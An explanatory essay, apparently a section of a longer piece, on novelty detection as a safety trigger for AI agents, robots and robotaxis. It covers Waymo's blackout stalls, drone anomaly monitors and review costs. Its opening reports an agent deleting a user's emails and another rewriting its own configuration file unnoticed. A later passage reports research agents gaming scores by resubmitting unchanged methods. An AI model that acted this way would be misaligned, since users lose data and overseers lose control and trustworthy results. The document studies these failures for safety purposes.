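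Whichever record the test uses, the agent shouldn't be able to change it. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident with OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents on a user's behalf. An agent had been told to ask for confirmation before acting, but lost that instruction when the software condensed a long working record to save space. The agent then began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another reported case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. An agent could lose or rewrite its own precedents in the same ways.

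### When the world moves instead

Change also comes from the agent's environment. Sheth and colleagues point out that an open-ended agent and its environment evolve together, so guidance that once worked can stop working. Other AI systems make this more likely. The firm's competitors may use them to rewrite their advertisements every hour, and its customers may use assistants to read the advertisements for them.

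Suppose other AI systems move the market by 0.1 units a week, in the units of the earlier illustration. In the sixth week, everything will look new to an assistant with a frozen history and a limit of 0.5, including repeating an old advertisement and doing nothing. Even without other AI systems, simple events keep happening for the first time. But if the history moves with the market, whatever becomes common will pass the test, including false claims if most advertisers start making them.

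A possible remedy comes from impact measures, which can compare an action with doing nothing at that moment. The test would subtract the novelty of waiting from the novelty of acting, so that it counts only the novelty the agent adds. This would allow an old advertisement in a changed market. However, it would miss changes that many agents make together. If a hundred agents each move the market by 0.01 units, they move it by one unit in total, which is twice the limit, but each agent's contribution is only a fiftieth of the limit.

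### Measuring novelty in research

Research is the clearest case of work that has to be new, and people have tried to measure its novelty automatically. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested how well the common methods work. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses about the puzzles in 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The preprints' authors then rated hypotheses based on their own papers, producing 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

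Bao and colleagues compared seven novelty metrics with these ratings. Two count unfamiliar word combinations, and others measure how far a hypothesis is from its source in meaning, how surprising its words are, or whether it follows logically from the source. Across 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, all seven metrics gave the higher score to the hypothesis that the scientist had rated as more novel about half the time, as would be expected by chance.

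One reason may be that most of these metrics compare a hypothesis only with a summary of the paper's background and puzzle, while a scientist compares it with a whole field. An old idea in unusual words can therefore score highly. The scientists also judged novelty against their own reference histories, since they rated hypotheses that resembled their own ideas as less novel.

When language models scored hypotheses for novelty separately, they identified the more novel one in only 30% to 43% of pairs, largely because they often gave both nearly the same score. When they chose between the two directly, they were right 53% to 61% of the time, but rewording the question could change their answers. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1, for example, gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.3 on a nine-point scale and the authors' hypotheses 6.2. A research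 agent that used such a judge to track its own progress would probably get inflated novelty scores.

A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, with 69% accuracy in biology and 64% in social science. They compare this with independent conference reviewers, who agree 61% of the time about which of two papers is better. Choosing the better paper is a different task from judging novelty, so the comparison doesn't show that the model judges novelty better than a second scientist would. The model's accuracy does suggest that expert judgements of novelty have some pattern that a machine can learn and the standard metrics miss.

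Even a perfect novelty metric would leave open whether novel research is riskier. An experiment from August 2026 is relevant because it required novelty instead of penalising it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent methods of training small language models out of bad behaviour. In two extra runs, an agent could test a method only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The judge assessed whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably have thought of the method.

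| | Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Score on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising | Higher with the filter | About the same |
| Safety in separate audits | Worse with the filter | Much better with the filter |

The audits used simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The novel method for sycophancy left the model only slightly safer than it was with no extra training, even though the method had scored better on the benchmarks. One filtered run for each problem can't establish a general relationship between novelty and safety. The results also concern new training methods, not new actions by the trained models. Still, they don't support the idea that more surprising methods are reliably more dangerous.

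The agents' own misconduct makes novelty look even less useful as a warning sign. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation. A novelty test would not flag an exact repeat like this, or like the office assistant's duplicate payment.

### What to limit instead

Researchers who study the safety of open-ended systems mostly look for other controls. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) attribute the difficulty to designers' indirect control over such systems. Instead of scoring the product, as in ordinary training, the designer of an open-ended search sets incentives and sees what emerges, much like the regulator of an economy. Evolution, their main example, rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people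 who use birth control. Attempts to steer such systems often backfire. For example, people released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, and the toads caused ecological havoc without solving it.

Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mainly propose experiments. One is to run a search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. The further apart the copies end up, the less predictable the search is. Another is to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. This penalises crashes without penalising novelty, but someone has to specify in advance that crashes are what to avoid.

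Sheth and colleagues add that safety tests of today's artifacts are weak evidence about later ones, and that safety, speed and novelty can't all be maximized at once. The trade-off is plausible where safety depends on people checking the results. It is weaker in a closed setting such as a board game, where a program can invent strategies at any speed without hurting anyone.

Two of the proposals are novelty limits in another form. One keeps exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, which works like a frozen history unless people keep adding to the safe set. The other limits how much each artifact may differ from the one before, which works like a moving history and so permits the 5-unit drift. Together they amount to the last row of the earlier table. The remaining proposals, which don't depend on novelty, include monitors that use little compute and pass suspicious cases to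 better ones, safety training and evaluation that continue as the system changes, and limits on what the system can do outside a sandbox (a closed test environment).

That last proposal is the best answer for many open-ended agents because it restricts new effects but not new content. Hughes and colleagues similarly hope that impact penalties could make open-ended exploration safer. The distinction between content and effects fails when the product is itself a way of acting, such as a new trading strategy, a new way for a robot to move, or a program that will replace the agent.

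## Should novelty forbid an action or prompt a closer look?

A novelty test can flag a new trading strategy, but it can't distinguish a swindle from a good idea. That limitation does the most damage when a flag alone is enough to forbid an action. Suppose the office assistant drafts a message telling a client's customers about an unpaid bill, and on the same day tries a new typeface. A ban on novelty stops both. If a flag only prompts a closer look, the manager can stop the message and keep the typeface. The test then only has to identify what is unfamiliar, and someone or something else judges the harm.

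### A fast check and a slow one

The second judge can be another program. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) built a two-stage monitor for robots such as delivery drones, which often can't wait for a person to decide.

Before the drone goes to work, its designers store descriptions of what it saw on ordinary flights. A small language model turns each description into an embedding, so that similar scenes get similar lists of numbers. In flight, the drone does the same with its current view and looks for the closest match in the store. The simplest score is

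score = −max cos(e, eᵢ),

where e is the embedding of the current view, the eᵢ are the stored ones, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. A view identical to a stored one scores −1, and less familiar views score higher. To set the threshold, Sinha and colleagues score each ordinary view against all the others and choose the value that 95% of them stay below.

About 5% of ordinary views will therefore set off the alarm. If the views were independent, ten checks a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. In practice, successive views are nearly the same, so the alarms would come in bunches, but a drone that made an emergency landing at each one would still complete very few deliveries.

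The alarm triggers a larger language model, which receives a description of the scene and a list of emergency options, such as landing in a field. The model reasons about whether the anomaly matters, then outputs a decision either to carry on or to take one of the options.

The drone keeps moving while the larger model works, so it could easily fly past its last chance to land. To prevent this, the planning software maintains a path to each emergency site and keeps the paths identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest the larger model should take. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part, which usually means slowing down, and it can still reach every site when the answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues proved that a drone that starts with at least one workable plan always keeps one, and that it reaches the chosen site within T + 1 steps of the alarm, where T is the length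 of the plan. The proof assumes that the answer comes in time and that the drone moves as predicted, and it doesn't cover whether the larger model chose well.

In 500 simulated emergencies, the drone reached the chosen site every time. The success rate was 23% with an earlier method that ignored the delay, and 15% for a drone that started planning only after it detected the danger.

The larger model was less reliable. In text scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 chose an emergency option for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. When it answered immediately, it did so for only 65% of the dangerous ones. In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check because the drone had not encountered one before. The larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo in this case, correctly let the drone land as planned.

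Better reasoning took longer. The fast check needed about 0.05 seconds, GPT-3.5 Turbo about 3, and GPT-4 about 19. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would travel 13 centimetres during the fast check and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. The simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds for an answer. Today's models are far more capable than these two GPT models, but a robot still has to balance the quality of a judgement against the time it takes.

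The fast stage also depends on how the system represents a scene. In a driving simulator, a detector that compared images directly gave false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes. When its stored images came only from routes without planted hazards, the rate rose to 57%, because the other roads looked slightly different. Detectors that compared text descriptions of the objects in view didn't have this problem.

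### Preparing for the alarm

Safety engineers have their own reason to treat an alarm as the start of an inquiry. Their *safety case* for a system is a structured, evidence-based argument that it is acceptably safe in specified conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that the guarantees no longer hold once the system leaves those conditions. An alarm therefore suggests that the evidence for safety may not apply, which is weaker than evidence of danger.

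Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector to distinguish three cases. A car built for Europe might encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside the conditions its designers planned for. It might encounter a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images, or a sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn. Each problem has a different remedy, and a novelty score alone won't show which one is needed. A test that compares the sign with the training data may even miss the last problem, because the data includes that sign. Under Hodge and colleagues' framework, developers decide before deployment what the system does immediately after an alert, how they will assess the alert, and how they will fix the cause.

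Sinha's group has since moved more of this work to before the alarm. The earlier drone can only choose among emergency sites that people have listed, but *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) lets the robot find its own. During normal flight, a model that processes images occasionally searches for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs", and the drone stores their coordinates. Another model lists about ten general kinds of danger, such as being near a person or a source of heat. After an alarm, the drone plans a path to a stored site and avoids anything whose description is unusually close to one of the dangers. The method treats a person on a ladder as a hazard even though it accepts a person or a ladder alone.

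On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe descriptions) of 0.90. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, judging each description as it came in, scored 0.87 and 0.85. But the other two embedding models scored only 0.73 and 0.66, and the best one for this robot did poorly on a set of boat scenarios. A designer who picked the wrong embedding model would get less accurate judgments than from a reasoning model, though the reasoning model would be slower.

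When Ganai and colleagues replaced the ten dangers with the single word "safe", balanced accuracy on all the data sets fell to between 0.50 and 0.63, close to guessing. So the second stage worked because it had a list of dangers, which novelty was supposed to make unnecessary. However, a list of general dangers is much easier to write. Nobody can name every way a robot might hurt someone, but "near a person" covers many of them.

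### When every car asks at once

Driverless cars have tested these ideas on public roads. In *2COOOL*, AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) call novel scenarios one of the most critical barriers to deploying these cars. They describe more than 200 dashcam videos of rare obstacles, including kangaroos and windblown plastic bags. A car may never have encountered either obstacle before, but it should brake hard only for the kangaroo.

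On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks, which had worked in smaller outages, out of caution in its early days. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them.

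According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, the first lights went out around noon, and its cars handled the outage for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars sat waiting at intersections, which added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. A worker's approval may have released some of those cars, and some stops had nothing to do with dark signals, so the figure doesn't show how many requests were unnecessary.

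SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

A small overload can create a long queue. Suppose that remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute (Waymo hasn't published its staffing levels). They can keep up with 38 requests a minute, but at 44 the queue grows by four cars a minute. After 55 minutes, 220 cars are waiting, and the next car to join the queue waits five and a half minutes. Blocked cars then slow the traffic around them, which can create more situations in which cars request help.

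Each car sent workers a reasonable question about a situation it could usually handle. What was unusual was that hundreds of cars did so at once, nearly all for the same reason. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that untangling them may be difficult if a system treats each car as independent. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so one person can now answer for the whole fleet a question that workers had been answering car by car.

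Asking for help also requires a connection. The power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could cause obstructions in an earthquake, flood or fire. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars each remote worker supports.

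### The closure that didn't stop the cars

In November 2026 the cars failed in the opposite way. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. Separately, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company said there were no injuries or collisions.

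This was the second suspension of the year, after one prompted by similar incidents in May. Waymo had made changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but the cars kept entering construction zones. In the terms used for novelty tests, the blackout led to too many requests for review, and the closure led to a missed harm. After the blackout, Waymo said it was changing its cars to cross dark intersections "more decisively". That change concerned city streets during power cuts, so it probably didn't cause the freeway incidents. But any company that makes its cars request review less often accepts some risk that they will keep driving when they should stop.

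It also isn't clear that a better novelty test would have helped. Construction closures are routine, and a car that has encountered thousands of orange cones may not classify a few more as novel. The car needed to recognize that the cones marked a closure.

The averages don't show either failure. Waymo's own figures, as Sataua reports them, show 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people. These results are good reasons to let the cars drive in ordinary conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about a citywide blackout, which accounts for hardly any of the miles. Unfamiliar conditions also continue to arise as the service grows. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever.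 So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep encountering situations they have no prepared response to.

California's response was limited. Waymo's cars may still drive on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, and the company can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Driverless freeway trips can resume when Waymo shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

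### Novelty as a trigger in law

Other regulators use novelty itself as a trigger for closer review. US aviation rules set detailed standards for aircraft. If an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that those standards don't adequately cover, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes *special conditions* for it, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to the existing rules. The manufacturer may use the feature if it meets these conditions.

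A review prompted by novelty can still miss a problem, even when it examines the right part. The Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries went through such a review, and the FAA issued special conditions for them in 2007. In January 2013, one battery caught fire on a parked plane in Boston, and smoke from another forced an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the American fleet. US accident investigators later concluded that Boeing's design hadn't protected against the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and that the FAA had failed to notice this during certification.

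The European Union's rules on novel food define novelty against an explicit reference history. A food can count as novel if people in the EU didn't eat it to a significant degree before May 15, 1997, and it falls into one of several listed categories. A company needs authorisation before it can sell such a food, which normally involves a safety assessment by the European Food Safety Authority. Approved foods go on an official list, so the reference history changes only through reviewed additions.

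Chia seeds needed authorisation under an earlier version of the EU's novel food rules, although people in Central America had eaten them for centuries. The current rules offer a shorter route for traditional foods from outside the EU with at least 25 years of safe use, unless a member state or the food authority raises a safety objection. Experience elsewhere makes the review lighter but doesn't remove it. A firm could likewise give its AI assistant's actions a quick check when they are new to the office but routine in many others.

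Both systems forbid anything new until it has been reviewed. The wait delays a new food or aircraft and costs money, but even two minutes can be too long for a car in the middle of an intersection.

### Written instructions for AI models

AI developers have begun to include similar ideas in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to reach novel conclusions when thinking through a question, but sets a very strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour when it acts. This is close to the distinction between new content and new effects. Under the constitution, if Claude's reasoning leads to a serious conflict with values that most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. It should also take special care with destructive actions, because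 pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

OpenAI's Model Spec focuses more on side effects than on convention. Under the spec, the assistant should keep unintended effects small, tell the user about significant ones, and be especially careful about steps that are hard to reverse. An assistant that deleted a firm's invoice archive to free disk space would therefore be at fault whether or not anyone had deleted an archive before.

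Neither document contains a reference history or a threshold. The model has to judge for itself whether an act is conventional or its side effects are serious, and it may judge badly in the same situations where it acts badly. A separate monitor can be useful even if it is cruder, because it is less likely to make mistakes in the same situations as the model.

### What review costs

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, its novelty test flags 5% of them, and a person spends two minutes reviewing each flag. Reviewing a day's 50,000 flags would take about 1,670 hours, or a full day's work for more than 200 people.

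The test in the earlier illustration, which flags 95% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, produces almost the same number of flags, about 50,090, of which 95 are for harmful actions. Reviewers therefore have to read for 17.6 hours to find each harmful action. If they cost €30 an hour and never make a mistake, review costs about €530 per harm prevented. Banning every flagged action would need no reviewers, but the company would lose the harmless actions. If each of those is worth €10, a ban costs about €5,300 per harm prevented, ten times as much as review. If each is worth only 10 cents, like a new typeface, the ban costs about €53. So review makes sense for actions worth more than the time it takes to check them, but a ban can be cheaper for trivial novelties.

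A language model could read the flags first, as in Sinha and colleagues' design. For this model, the table uses GPT-4's error rates with the air taxi, but the rates for office work might be quite different.

| Out of a million actions, 100 of them harmful | People read every flag | A language model filters the flags first |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that people read | 50,090 | About 5,100 |
| Hours of reading a day | 1,670 | 170 |
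| Harmful actions that reach a person | 95 | 85 |
| Reading time per harmful action found | 17.6 hours | 2 hours |

The filter saves 1,500 hours a day but lets through about ten more harmful actions. Finding each of them would take roughly 144 hours, or €4,300. That would be well worth spending if the ten might include the destruction of a customer's records, but not if they are clumsy letters.

These figures assume that reviewers stay attentive, but a reviewer who reads 240 flags in a working day will see a real harm only about once every two days. The number of flags also varies from day to day, so a company that hires enough people for the average of 50,000 will have too few when a power cut or a software update makes everything look new at once.

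### Which actions to review first

Reversibility and stakes are alternative triggers, and they pick out different actions.

| The office assistant's action | New? | Hard to undo? | High stakes? | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort invoices into folders by colour | Yes | No | No | Do it and keep a record |
| Run the monthly payroll | No | Partly | Yes | Compare the total with last month's |
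| Tell a client's customers about an unpaid bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask the manager first |
| Pay the same bill twice | No | Usually not | Depends on the amount | Run a specific check for duplicates |

If novelty alone triggers a review, the manager checks the coloured folders but not the payroll. With stakes as the only trigger, the manager would check the payroll every month, which is more than a routine payment needs but better than no check at all. No general trigger reliably catches the duplicate payment, so somebody has to anticipate that problem.

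Combining triggers also reduces the work. If one in ten of the 50,000 flagged actions is hard to undo, people can review those 5,000 before they happen, which takes about 167 hours. The other 45,000 can go ahead, and people can check a sample afterwards. This saves about as much work as the language-model filter, but the harms that slip through are mostly ones the company can repair, provided it notices them in time.

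Reversibility can't fully replace novelty as a test, because people and programs use past cases to judge whether an action can be undone. An assistant that has restored hundreds of deleted files has good reason to think it can restore another. It has no such evidence about a message to a client's customers, and might wrongly assume that an apology would undo the damage. Estimates of the stakes have the same weakness. For a new action, the company could require proof that it can be undone, such as a backup that somebody has already restored, and send the action for review if there is none.
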